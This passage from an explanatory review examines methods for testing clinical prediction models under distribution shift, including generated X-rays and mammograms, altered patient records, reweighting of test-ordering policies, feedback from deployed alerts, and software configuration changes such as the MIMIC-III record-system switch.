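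These tests show that editing can expose a shortcut that the tester already suspects. They don't measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose, because the edited sets contain only cases where relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in performance may not reflect real use if the edits are poor, and that they cannot rule out unwanted changes to the images. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes a later text-guided editor, reports that an enlarged heart often appeared regardless of the prompt.

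RadEdit is also poorly suited to simulating a new scanner, because a new scanner changes the whole image and leaves no region to mask. Its COVID-19 test concerns acquisition shift, but the edits remove the disease and leave the marks of the scanner and hospital unchanged.

### Generated images compared with real ones

Stammel and colleagues tested whether counterfactual images predict real changes in performance. They used two image collections, PadChest for detecting pneumonia and EMBED, an American mammography collection, for classifying breast density into four categories. They trained two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, each from three random starting points.

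For PadChest, the researchers trained classifiers on images from one scanner, either Philips or IDC, and tested them on images from the other. They did the same with recorded sex, and then changed scanner and sex together. For mammography, they trained classifiers on images from one scanner, the Selenia Dimensions, and tested them on images from three others. Each time, they compared the change in performance on real images with the change on generated ones, which came from a layered generator like that of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues.

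The real images came from different patients, so Stammel and colleagues matched the groups by pneumonia and age in PadChest and by breast density in EMBED. For the chest X-rays, they measured performance by average precision, which is affected by prevalence. Before matching, 6.1 per cent of one scanner's test images showed pneumonia, compared with 2.0 per cent of the other's.

The baseline was five classical perturbations of the original test images: gamma of 1.7, contrast multiplied by 1.7, brightness by 1.5, sharpness by 2.5, and Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. The table compares both methods with the real changes. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the simulated and real changes follow a straight line.

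| Change | Pearson, generated | Pearson, best classical | Tau, generated | Tau, best classical | Correct direction, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower | 96% |

The generated images even predicted that performance would *rise* on the IDC scanner, which the classical perturbations failed to do.

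But the correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. It comes from 18 results, nine for classifiers moved to the Philips scanner, where performance fell, and nine for classifiers moved to IDC, where it rose. Two groups that far apart produce a high correlation even if the simulation cannot distinguish between classifiers within a group.

Kendall's tau suggests that the simulation could not rank the classifiers within each group. The 18 results form 153 pairs, 81 of which compare classifiers from different groups. If every classifier changed in the same direction as its group, a simulation that predicts the directions correctly gets all 81 pairs right. Guessing the other 72 would give a tau of about 81/153, or 0.53, slightly more than the observed 0.49. A buyer who wants to know which classifier will cope best with a particular new scanner therefore learns almost nothing from this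 result. There may have been little to predict, since the nine classifiers were three copies each of three designs, and the differences between copies may be mostly chance.

The other X-ray results are better in this respect. Even if the simulation ordered every pair from different groups correctly, the average tau within groups would still have to be about 0.36 for recorded sex and 0.26 for the combined change to produce the reported values. But the results are not independent of one another.

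The next table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted change, in average precision for X-rays and ROC-AUC for mammograms.

| Target images | Generated | Best classical |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray, IDC | 0.032 | 0.031 (blur) |
| X-ray, Philips | 0.017 | 0.041 (sharpness) |
| X-ray, male patients | 0.013 | 0.018 (brightness) |
| X-ray, female patients | 0.011 | 0.017 (gamma) |
| Mammogram, Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 (gamma) |
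| Mammogram, Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 (contrast, sharpness or blur) |
| Mammogram, Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 (gamma) |

When scanner and sex changed together, the generated images had the smallest error in all four combinations. Blur was slightly closer on the IDC scanner, but a tester could not have known beforehand to choose it, and its error was 0.045 on the Philips scanner.

The generated mammograms underestimated the loss in performance on the Senograph 2000D. The classical perturbations barely changed performance, so their errors of 0.033 to 0.040 roughly equal the real loss. The generated images had an error of 0.031, so they reproduced only a small part of that loss. On the Lorad scanner, all five classical perturbations came closer to the real change than the generated images did, probably because the real change was also tiny. More than 90 per cent of EMBED comes from the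 Selenia Dimensions, according to *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), so the generator had few examples of the other scanners. This may explain the poor result for the 2000D, although the prediction for the Clearview was very accurate.

The comparison also favours the generator because each classical perturbation had a single fixed severity, and because the generator had learned from images taken on the target scanner, while the blur and contrast settings used no information about it. A fairer comparison would use a tone curve fitted to unlabelled images from the same scanner. If the curve predicted the losses equally well, testers would have a much simpler method that doesn't need a causal graph.

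### Whether generated images can replace real data

Stammel and colleagues trained each generator on images from every scanner in the experiment, including the target scanners. They withheld the diagnostic labels and the patients used for evaluation. A hospital using their method therefore doesn't have to diagnose or match patients on the new scanner, but it still needs images from that scanner.

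Generating test images can save considerable time. After matching, only 2,542 real images, including 153 cases of pneumonia, remained for the test on the IDC scanner. For a rarer disease, a hospital might wait years to collect enough cases on a new scanner, but a generator could convert diagnosed images from the old one that are already in its archive.

Each generated image is paired with its original, so a tester can count how many patients' results change. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers on data with an increasingly strong false link between effusion and view (whether the X-rays pass through the patient from front to back or back to front). When they regenerated each image in the other view, the share of predictions that changed rose from 11 per cent without the false link to 47 per cent at its strongest. ROC-AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so a tester relying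 on it alone would have missed the problem.

This approach doesn't help with a scanner that nobody has used yet, because the generator has no examples of its images. Generators are also vulnerable to acquisition shift. Xing and colleagues moved one from the CheXpert collection to another X-ray collection and used it to reproduce images unchanged. It distorted the area around the lungs, even after they had retrained the part that responds to attributes. The average visual difference from the original was 0.092, on a scale where 0 means no difference, and fell to 0.015 only when they also retrained the part that encodes and decodes images.

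Pretraining reduces the number of images required. With 5 per cent of the new collection, the adapted generator changed the view successfully in 99.3 per cent of images, compared with 68.4 per cent for one trained from scratch on the same 5 per cent. A hospital could start testing soon after the first images arrive, or borrow images from another hospital that already has the scanner. However, borrowed images also reflect the other hospital's patients and practices, and the generator may learn these differences as effects of the scanner.

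Once a hospital has the new scanner, it can check the generator directly by scanning a few volunteers on both the old and new machines. This is easiest with MRI, which involves no X-rays. The real second scan shows what the generated one should have looked like, apart from differences in the volunteer's position and random noise. There is no such check for images generated to change a patient's recorded sex. Stammel and colleagues caution that changing recorded sex in an image may also change related anatomy, scanning habits or misleading cues, so the result does not isolate the effect of biological sex.

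## Altered patient records and changes in clinical practice

A tester can alter a patient's record by overwriting a number, without a generative model. It is harder to know what else in the record should change with it, and whether the clinical model's prediction should stay the same. Hospitals also change how they produce records, for instance by ordering a blood test for more patients. This affects the whole population of records, so testers simulate it by giving some kinds of patients more weight in the test set and others less.

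### Altering, removing and delaying values

The simplest perturbation replaces one value with another, such as a heart rate of 80 with one of 84 or 140. Removing a value is more complicated, because software usually fills the gap before the model runs. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) used intensive-care records covering 48 hours. Preprocessing filled a missing vital sign with the patient's most recent value or, if there was none, with a value from the normal range. If a tester deletes every glucose measurement from the record of a patient with dangerously low blood sugar, the model therefore receives normal glucose values. The data also marked each filled-in value, but testing is needed to show whether a model uses these markers.

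A test result may be missing from a patient's record because the laboratory lost it or because no doctor ordered the test. Doctors mostly order tests for patients they are worried about, so the order itself helps predict disease, whatever the result. The tester simulates a lost result by deleting the value but keeping the order, and a test that was never ordered by deleting both.

To test the effect of delays, the tester needs to know when staff measured each value and when it reached the database. The tester keeps the measurement time, makes the arrival time later, and runs the model on only the values that would have arrived by the time of the prediction. Suppose a patient's breathing rate rises from 18 a minute at 8 o'clock to 24 at 10 o'clock and 32 at noon. With a two-hour delay, a prediction made at noon uses the 24. With a four-hour delay, it uses the 18, so a patient in trouble looks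 healthy. The two data feeds that Ötles and colleagues compared in Michigan differed in this way. Faulty software can also drop values or convert them to the wrong unit, usually for many patients at once.

### Keeping the record possible

An altered record should describe a patient who could exist. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) adds this condition to the searches that testers use on images. Its records are people's answers to a health questionnaire, and each altered record must stay within the perturbation budget and satisfy 247 medical rules. When the search changes values in a way that breaks a rule, the program moves those values back until the record satisfies the rules again.

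Some of the rules set a range for each value. Others are conditional, such as the rule that a pregnant patient must be female and between 15 and 50 years old. Correlation rules require related variables, such as infection and fever, to stay about as strongly linked as they are in real data. A single record has no correlation, so a tester can check these rules only on a set of altered records.

Such rules can easily be too strict. Liu caps systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, at 140 for people under 60 and at 160 for people aged 80 and over, but many real patients exceed these limits. Another rule requires anyone with diabetes to have a glucose level more than one standard deviation above the average, although treatment keeps many diabetics below that. These rules reject records that are unusual but possible, so a tester who adopted them would exclude some of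 the patients who most need an alert.

Exact relationships between values are easier to enforce. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, adds up scores for eye opening (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6). If a tester lowers the eye score by two points, the total must also fall by two. Any value that software calculates from the record must likewise match the edited data. For models that could not take a time series as input, Pias and colleagues turned 17 vital signs into 714 summary values by calculating six statistics, such as the minimum and the mean, for each of seven stretches of the 48 hours. A tester who edited only the minimum oxygen level would probably leave it in conflict with the mean. It is safer to change the hourly measurements and let the software recalculate the summaries.

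### Whether the prediction should move

Some alterations should make no difference. A breathing rate of 17 instead of 16 is within the error of counting breaths, so the perturbation is label-preserving and the estimated risk should barely change. If f is the model, x the original record and x′ the altered one, the tester chooses a tolerance t and requires

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ t

Other alterations make the patient sicker, and then a prediction that stays the same is wrong. If the breathing rate rises from 16 to 40, the tester requires

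f(x′) − f(x) ≥ m

With m = 0, the test checks only that the risk does not fall. A larger m requires a minimum rise, and an even stricter version requires the new risk to cross the alert threshold.

A model that gave every patient a risk of 13 per cent would pass every stability test, yet it would be useless. Pias and colleagues call the missing quality responsiveness and warn that efforts to make models stable may reduce it. A common measure of stability is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

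|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of records. The useless model has an L of zero, the best possible value. For the same reason, a worst-case search with a perturbation budget makes sense for records only if the budget is too small to include a real deterioration.

To test how a model responds to a change, the tester also has to know which direction is worse, and for many vital signs this depends on the starting value. Raising systolic blood pressure from 80 to 120 should lower the estimated risk of death, while raising it from 120 to 220 should increase it. A logistic regression that multiplies blood pressure by a single weight moves the risk in the same direction over the whole range, so it must fail at least one of these tests.

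### Healthy patients made critically ill on paper

Pias and colleagues tested the responsiveness of models that predict death in hospital. They trained the main models on 21,139 samples from MIMIC-III, an American collection of intensive-care records. Of these samples, 13.2 per cent ended in death. They then took real records of survivors with healthy vital signs and moved one or more signs into a range that medical references regard as critical, staying between the lowest and highest values in the data. These records and others with varied coma scores made up a total of 177,507 altered records. The models were expected to predict death for a persistently critical patient.

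For three of the models, the table shows how many of these patients each one flagged. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the record hour by hour. The channel-wise version processes the vital signs separately before combining them.

| Patients flagged as high risk (%) | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign critical | 37.7 | 37.8 | 22.4 |
| Several critical | 6.2 | 45.7 | 69.3 |
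| One sign worsening over 48 hours (9 cases) | 22 | 56 | 44 |
| Three signs worsening (3 cases) | 67 | 100 | 0 |

For patients who were breathing far too fast, the channel-wise network's estimated risk averaged 0.05, below the alert threshold of 0.22. Neither LSTM detected dangerously slow breathing. A transformer was more responsive but missed slow breathing too, along with high temperatures. The paper's headline figure is that the mortality models failed to detect 66 per cent of "injuries", a word it otherwise uses for the coma cases.

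These percentages depend on labels that are open to question. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the altered records, and the researchers inferred the other 177,489 labels from published ranges for healthy people. But a patient with one abnormal vital sign and otherwise healthy values may well survive. The problem is clearer in the study's tests of models that predict five-year survival from breast cancer. Pias and colleagues treated even tumours under 20 millimetres as critical and counted a missing alert as a failure. Yet 87.3 per cent of the patients in the data survived, so a model was probably right not to raise an alert for a small tumour.

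The results on direction are more convincing because they rest only on the assumption that a sicker patient should not receive a lower risk. When six vital signs were critically high at once, the channel-wise network raised its estimate in over 90 per cent of cases and the ordinary LSTM in two-thirds, while the logistic regression lowered its estimate in every case. The channel-wise network also gave a risk of 0.01 to a patient with normal eye and speech scores and a movement score of 1, but 0.58 to one with a movement score of 3, who is less badly injured. This looks like a clear error, though a patient who talks normally and cannot move at all is unusual. The researchers included every combination of scores, so some cases may break the rule that a record should be possible.

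A tester who correctly predicts the direction of a change can still overestimate its size. Among records of breast cancer patients who had died, the model flagged 65.8 per cent when the researchers set the tumour's grade to 3 and 63.9 per cent when they set it to 4, the most aggressive grade. They call this inconsistent, but in the original data 19 per cent of patients with grade 3 tumours died (15,628 of 81,749), compared with 21 per cent of those with grade 4 (640 of 3,002). Training on these patients gave the model little basis for treating the grades differently.

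The altered records also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The tests of constantly critical vital signs started from only five patients' records, and the tests of worsening started from another three, so an oddity in one patient's record could affect thousands of cases.

Pias and colleagues used a gradient search to choose the changes for the 12 worsening patients. The search started from a survivor's record and altered it to increase the LSTM's loss, which for a survivor means increasing the estimated risk of death. It therefore found the kinds of deterioration to which the LSTM responded most. This may be why the LSTM caught all three patients with several worsening signs while the channel-wise network caught none. The LSTM's average estimated risk for these three was 0.23, just over the threshold.

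The records with several critical signs were much further from the training data than the ordinary test set was. Their Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values must move to turn one distribution into another, was 33.4, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary test set. Pias and colleagues expected models to do badly on records this different from their training data, but consider such failures unacceptable because a real patient could arrive in that condition. Adding artificial examples of the rarer outcome to the training data, or giving that outcome more weight, hardly helped. The researchers suggest applying simple medical rules first, so that an obviously critical patient triggers an alert without any prediction. This seems sensible for single vital signs, where the rules are short and well known, though the researchers note that writing such rules for time series would take considerable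 work.

### The worst subsample of a chosen size

If doctors start ordering a test for more patients, the mix of records changes, even though each record may still look ordinary. Altering records one at a time does not show the effect of such a change in practice. A tester can imitate the new mix by selecting a subset of the existing test data.

Subbaswamy and Adams divide the variables into three groups. Z contains those whose distribution must stay the same, such as age and disease. W contains those that may shift given Z, such as whether a doctor ordered the test. V contains everything else, such as the test's result. The joint distribution then splits into

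P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) P(W | Z) P(Z)

and only the middle factor, P(W | Z), changes. In this example, it describes how doctors decide whom to test. The patients themselves stay the same, and so does the distribution of results among tested patients with a given age and disease status.

The tester then chooses a share of the records, written 1 − α, and looks for the subsample of that size with the highest expected loss:

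R = maximum over h of E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α), with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α

The function h gives the share of records to keep for each combination of W and Z, and μ is the model's average loss for that combination. The condition on the right makes the method keep the same share of every kind of patient defined by Z. If 10 per cent of the patients in the test set are sick, 10 per cent of those in the worst subsample are also sick.

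Selecting records by the average loss for a combination keeps the method from just collecting the model's mistakes. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* points out that any classifier that is right about 80 per cent of patients is wrong about everyone in its worst fifth, so its failure on that group is not evidence about a change in practice. Because the average losses are unknown, Subbaswamy and Adams estimate them with another machine-learning model. They fit it on one part of the data, use it to select records in another part, and correct the result with the actual losses in that second part.

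They tried the method on a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) for diagnosing sepsis. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, of which 2.1 per cent involved sepsis, and the evaluation used 10,000 patients outside the training set. They held demographics and disease status fixed and let doctors' decisions to order a laboratory test vary. Doctors had ordered the test for 11 per cent of patients at this hospital and 23 per cent at another hospital in the same network with similar patients.

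As the subsample shrank, accuracy fell and the share of patients with the test rose, reaching 23 per cent in the worst 39 per cent of the records. The theory implies only that accuracy at the other hospital should be no lower than in this subsample. The two accuracies were about equal, and both were lower than at the first hospital.

This is one of the few direct checks of a simulated change in practice against a real one, and the method passed. But the check covers only one model and one pair of hospitals, and a close match with a worst case is partly luck, since the real hospital could have changed its testing in a less harmful way. Accuracy is also a weak measure for sepsis, because a model that never flagged anyone would be 97.9 per cent accurate on these data. The match therefore does not show that the method correctly predicted the number of missed cases. There are about 210 septic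 patients among the 10,000, and the worst 39 per cent contains only about 82 of them.

The experiment may also have shifted more than the ordering of tests. Subbaswamy and Adams show that a shift in P(W | Z) represents a change of policy only if Z contains enough of what influenced the original decisions. Doctors look at vital signs as well as demographics before ordering a test. If tested patients tend to have higher fevers, a subsample with twice as many tests will also contain more fever, even though a change in ordering policy would not raise patients' temperatures. Including in Z the vital signs taken before the order would prevent this.

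Subbaswamy and Adams also used the subsamples to describe where the model would perform poorly. As the subsamples got smaller, the correlation between sepsis and test orders weakened, which suggests that the model would be less accurate at a hospital that tests patients widely instead of selectively. Even so, doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly. In every subsample, the model was more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside score for recognising deterioration. The comparison was biased towards qSOFA, because the method had chosen the subsamples to be hard for the model.

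### Shifting the odds of a test

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* replaces the size of a subsample with a number that describes the change in practice. Let O be 1 if a doctor orders the test and 0 otherwise, A the patient's age and Y the disease. The log-odds of an order are η(A, Y) = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that such a patient gets the test. The method adds δ to them:

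P_δ(O = 1 | A, Y) = σ(η(A, Y) + δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This multiplies every patient's odds of getting the test by e^δ, so a positive δ increases testing and a negative δ reduces it. δ can also differ between sick and healthy patients.

To estimate performance after the change, the tester gives each record a weight equal to its new probability divided by its old one:

w = e^(δO) (1 + e^η) / (1 + e^(η + δ))

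The new error rate is the average of the weighted errors. Finally, the tester searches within a bound, such as |δ| ≤ 1, for the δ that produces the highest error.

In an invented example, 10 per cent of 100,000 patients are sick, and doctors test 80 per cent of the sick and 20 per cent of the healthy. Lowering the log-odds of testing by 1 for everyone cuts the odds to 37 per cent of what they were, so doctors now test about 60 per cent of the sick and 8 per cent of the healthy. The table gives the model's error rates and the effect of this change.

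| Group | Patients | Error rate | Errors | Weight | Patients after | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 8,000 | 10% | 800 | 0.74 | 5,954 | 595 |
| Sick, untested | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 | 2.02 | 4,046 | 2,428 |
| Healthy, tested | 18,000 | 20% | 3,600 | 0.42 | 7,580 | 1,516 |
| Healthy, untested | 72,000 | 5% | 3,600 | 1.14 | 82,420 | 4,121 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 9,200 | | 100,000 | 8,660 |

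With less testing, the number of sick patients the model misses rises from 2,000 to 3,023, or from 20 to 30 per cent of the sick. Total error still falls, from 9.2 to 8.7 per cent, but only because healthy people are nine times as numerous and the model makes fewer mistakes about them when they have not had the test.

A search for the δ between −1 and 1 with the highest total error would not reveal this. It would return δ = 1, where total error is 11.4 per cent but the error among the sick falls to 14 per cent. If the tester counts each missed sick patient as three false alarms, the search returns δ = −1 instead. The worst case therefore depends as much on how the tester measures harm as on which shifts the tester allows.

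With a single δ, the tester can try many values and keep the one that gives the highest loss. This becomes impractical when many variables may shift, each with its own δ, and finding the maximum reweighted loss is generally computationally intractable. Reweighting also becomes unreliable when the weights are large. If doctors had tested only 1 per cent of healthy patients, a large δ could give each of those patients a weight of nearly 100, and the estimate would depend on a few people. A search over many shifts tends to select those where this noise exaggerates the loss.

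The method therefore replaces the loss near δ = 0 with a quadratic curve:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δG + ½δ²H

G is the slope of the loss at δ = 0 and H is its curvature. For a single δ that applies to everyone, they are

G = E[cov(ℓ, O | A, Y)] and H = E[cov(ℓ, (O − p)² | A, Y)]

The covariance in G measures whether the model errs more on tested or untested patients of the same age and disease status. G and H both come from the original data without weights. With several shifts, G becomes a list of slopes and H a table of curvatures, but efficient algorithms can still find the worst combination of shifts whose overall size stays within a given bound.

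In the example, G is 0.0136 and H is 0.0178. The curve gives a total error of 8.7 per cent at δ = −1 and 11.4 per cent at δ = 1, the same as the exact results after rounding. The approximation is good only for moderate shifts. At δ = 4 it gives 28.8 per cent, while the correct figure is 18.1 per cent.

The paper compares both kinds of search on artificial photographs of faces, using a gender classifier and 31 separate shifts in attributes such as glasses and baldness. The approximation took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 for the reweighted search, and found a more harmful shift in 96 per cent of simulations. Its shifts lowered average accuracy from 91.2 to 87.4 per cent. Those from the reweighted search lowered it only to 88.9 per cent, although that search had predicted 82.1. With a bound five times as wide, the approximation predicted an accuracy of 46.6 per cent when the true figure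 was 64.8, but reweighting the data for the same shift gave 62.5. It therefore seems best to find the shift with the approximation and measure its effect by reweighting. The researchers could check these estimates because they could generate images under each shift. The paper's laboratory-testing example is also a simulation, so the paper has no comparison of real hospitals like the one by Subbaswamy and Adams, which used two.

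### When the worst subsample makes no medical sense

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* mainly criticizes the worst-subsample approach because a subsample of ordinary-sounding size can represent an absurd hospital. In an invented example, the model does worst on untested sick patients, who make up exactly 20 per cent of the sick, and on tested healthy patients, who make up exactly 20 per cent of the healthy. The worst 20 per cent subsample must keep the disease rate at 10 per cent, so it contains only these two groups. It represents a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, where the model's error is 24 per cent.

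A larger subsample is less extreme but has the same tendency. In the worst 60 per cent, doctors test 67 per cent of the sick and 33 per cent of the healthy, and the error is 11.7 per cent. Testing has become less common for the sick and more common for the healthy, whereas a new budget or guideline would more plausibly move both rates in the same direction. The tester cannot require the rates to move together by choosing the size of the subsample.

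The paper demonstrates the alternative on simulated patients. Half were sick, 73 per cent of the sick and 27 per cent of the healthy were tested, and the model's accuracy was 75 per cent. With no limit on the shifts, the worst case was again a hospital that tested only healthy people, and accuracy fell to 16 per cent. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, medical experts reject this result. Limiting how far the change for sick patients could differ from the change for healthy ones raised the worst-case accuracy to 50 per cent, but in that case nobody was tested. Requiring the same δ for everyone and limiting the fall in testing to 20 percentage points gave a believable worst case, with an accuracy of 69 per cent.

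This is a good way to build a robustness set, because experts can judge a testing rate much more easily than a value of α. But like any list of drifts, the set covers only changes somebody has thought of, and the paper warns that leaving out an important one can create false confidence. A subsample can reveal a combination nobody considered, and a tester can guard against absurd combinations by reporting the subsample's composition. In the invented example, the share of patients tested rises from 26 to 90 per cent in the worst 20 per cent subsample, which any clinician would question. Subbaswamy and Adams avoided this problem in their comparison of hospitals by choosing the subsample size that matched a real testing rate.

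### When the model itself changes practice

A prediction model can itself change clinical practice. Doctors treat patients differently because of its alerts, and the results enter the records that developers later use to evaluate or retrain it.

Suppose a model raises an alert for 100 of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom would die without extra treatment. Of the other 900 patients, 20 die. Before doctors act on the alerts, the model's sensitivity is 40/60, or 67 per cent, and its specificity is 880/940, or 94 per cent. Then doctors treat the 100 patients early and save 20 of them. Those 20 now count as false alarms, so sensitivity falls to 20/40, or 50 per cent, and specificity to 880/960, or 92 per cent, even though the alerts helped save them. If developers retrain the model on the new records, it will estimate the risk for similar patients at 20 per cent instead of 40. With an alert threshold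 of 30 per cent, the retrained model would stop raising alerts for such patients, and those whom early treatment would have saved might die.

A 2023 simulation in *Annals of Internal Medicine* used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions to estimate how large such effects might be. Its three scenarios, summarised in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, involved models that predicted death and acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care.

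| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model and retrains it once | The model loses 9 to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney model, then develops a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8 to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital introduces both models together | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28% |

Alerts from a kidney model can make a mortality model less accurate because they change how doctors treat the patients whose deaths the mortality model predicts. A hospital with a dozen models could therefore find that one has become less accurate even though the model, the scanners and the patient population have not changed.

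The ranges are wide, and the simulation depends on assumptions about how often doctors follow an alert and how much the treatment helps. It shows that the effect can be serious under plausible conditions, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect at any particular hospital. The researchers recommend simulating each model's updating plan at each site before use. They also want hospitals to record when a prediction influenced a decision, since most proposed remedies need this information. In the example, this record would let developers distinguish patients whose risk was low from patients whose treatment worked.

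Unlike a change in test ordering, this kind of drift alters patient outcomes. To imitate it, the tester has to take some patients who died, decide that an alert would have saved them, and relabel them as survivors.

### Events absent from the data

Choosing a subsample and reweighting by δ both reuse the records in the test set, so they can change how much each patient counts but cannot add patients who were never recorded. If no one in the data has had a certain blood test, neither method can show how the model would perform on patients who have. Subbaswamy and Adams give the example of emergency department records, which cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

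This rules out some of the changes that hospitals worry about most, including new diseases, new drugs and new laboratory methods. It also rules out changes in what a finding means. Both methods assume that patients with the same values of the fixed and shifted variables look as they did before. This assumption failed for the sepsis alert in Michigan during the pandemic, and no reweighting of earlier records would have predicted the spurious alerts.

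A tester can edit a patient's record to add an event that was never recorded, as Pias and colleagues did with combinations of vital signs, but the outcome for the resulting invented patient is unknown. Reweighting uses records from real patients with known outcomes. A hospital that plans to order an existing test more often can rely mainly on reweighting. If it plans to introduce a new test, it can edit records to check whether the model responds sensibly to the results, but it will need outcomes from the first real patients tested to measure the model's error rate.

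## Changes to software settings and data feeds

A model's output can change even while a hospital treats the same kinds of patients and measures them on the same machines. A configuration change is a change to the software around a model or to its settings. If m stands for a patient's raw measurements and c for all the settings between the measurement and the clinician's screen, the output is

s = F(m, c)

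A configuration change alters the software settings or data feeds (c) but not how patients are measured (m), which a new scanner protocol or blood test would change. The same measurements then reach the model in a different form or get a different output from it. A tester who has kept the raw data can tell which kind of change shifted the outputs by running recent patients' data through the old software. If the old pattern of outputs returns, the configuration was responsible.

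The patient's diagnosis does not depend on the software settings, so almost every configuration change leaves the correct label unchanged. The exception is a fault that removes all the evidence, because the system should then give no diagnosis.

### The settings that change

| Setting | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The laboratory switches haemoglobin from g/dL to g/L | A healthy 14 becomes 140 |
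| Code mapping | The pharmacy gives a drug a new identifier | The patient seems not to take the drug |
| Feed delay | Blood results arrive six hours later | The model uses old results or none |
| Missing field | Software enters 70 kg for an unrecorded weight | A small child appears to weigh 70 kg |
| Image resizing | An update changes how software shrinks images | Small details fade or vanish |
| Intensity window | Software applies bone settings to a head CT | The brain turns an almost even grey |
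| Threshold | The hospital lowers it from 0.50 to 0.40 | The same scores produce more alerts |
| Numerical precision | A faster version uses 16-bit numbers | Scores change slightly |
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | The same input gets a different score |

Resizing an image can remove a finding without making the image look altered. Suppose software shrinks an X-ray from 2,048 to 224 pixels across, so each new pixel replaces a block about nine pixels wide. If the software keeps one pixel from each block, a bright speck three pixels wide has about a one-in-nine chance of appearing in the smaller image. If an update makes the software average each block, the speck always appears, but with at most about a ninth of its original contrast.

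An intensity window is the range of CT densities that software spreads over the grey scale. For a window with centre L and width W, a density of H becomes the pixel value

x = (H − L)/W + ½

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. Grey and white matter in the brain differ by about 7 units of density. In a brain window 80 units wide, this is 22 of 255 grey levels. In a bone window 2,000 units wide, it is less than one level, so most of the difference is lost when the software saves the image.

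Lower numerical precision usually matters only for patients whose scores are close to the alert threshold. Near 0.5, 16-bit numbers are about 0.0002 apart, so a score of 0.4999 is rounded to 0.5000 and triggers an alert at a threshold of 0.50. Large values are a bigger danger because the common 16-bit format cannot store numbers above 65,504, so a normal platelet count of 250,000 per microlitre is stored as infinity.

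Guan and colleagues count empty fields and default values among data anomalies, which they define as inputs far outside the training data. A weight of zero fits this definition, but a default chosen to look normal lies well inside the training data, so it is harder to notice.

### A new record system in intensive care

In 2008, the Boston hospital whose intensive-care records make up MIMIC-III switched its record system from CareVue to MetaVision, and the codes for measurements changed. Heart rate, for instance, went from code 211 to code 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how this affected models that predict death in intensive care from a patient's first 24 hours there. The public version of MIMIC-III hides the dates, so they obtained special access to the year of each stay. For each year from 2003, they trained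 models on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

The models received either the 181 original codes or 68 quantities into which experts had grouped them, with all values converted to common units. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over the years and the largest fall from the first test year. GRU-D is a network designed to handle missing values.

| Model | Average, original codes | Average, grouped | Largest fall, original codes | Largest fall, grouped |
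|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A model that relies on code 211 for a patient's pulse receives no value from a MetaVision record, even if the pulse was measured. Both versions of the data describe the same patients in the same years, so a change in patients cannot explain why the random forest lost 0.29 with one version and 0.06 with the other.

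Most models did not recover quickly even after they were retrained on data that included records from the new system, and GRU-D began to recover only after about two years. Nestor and colleagues also grouped the codes automatically by their written descriptions. This helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the other two models still did not recover. When the researchers mixed all the years at random, the random forest's ROC-AUC was 0.82, so a test that ignored the dates would have hidden the problem.

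The fall of 0.29 is probably larger than a hospital would see in practice, because engineers who replace a whole record system know the codes will change and would translate them before switching the model back on. They are more likely to miss a few codes among thousands, and the study does not measure how much harm that would do.

### Separating the pipeline from the passage of time

The Michigan infection model changed its data feed and moved into a new year at once. Its ROC-AUC was 0.778 on patients from 2019–20, with data from the research database, and 0.767 on patients from 2020–21, with data from the live feed. To separate the two causes, Ötles and colleagues later extracted the 2020–21 patients again through the research database, which gave 0.783. The loss then splits into two parts:

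0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The −0.005 is the effect of time and the 0.016 is the effect of the pipeline. If the pipeline had not changed, the model would have ranked patients slightly better in the second year, even though that year fell during the pandemic.

The estimates are uncertain because only 188 of the 26,864 hospital stays in 2020–21 involved the infection. The 95 per cent interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no loss. The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling each data set separately, which suits a comparison between years. But both versions of the 2020–21 data contain the same patients, so resampling them in pairs would probably have given a more precise estimate of the pipeline's effect.

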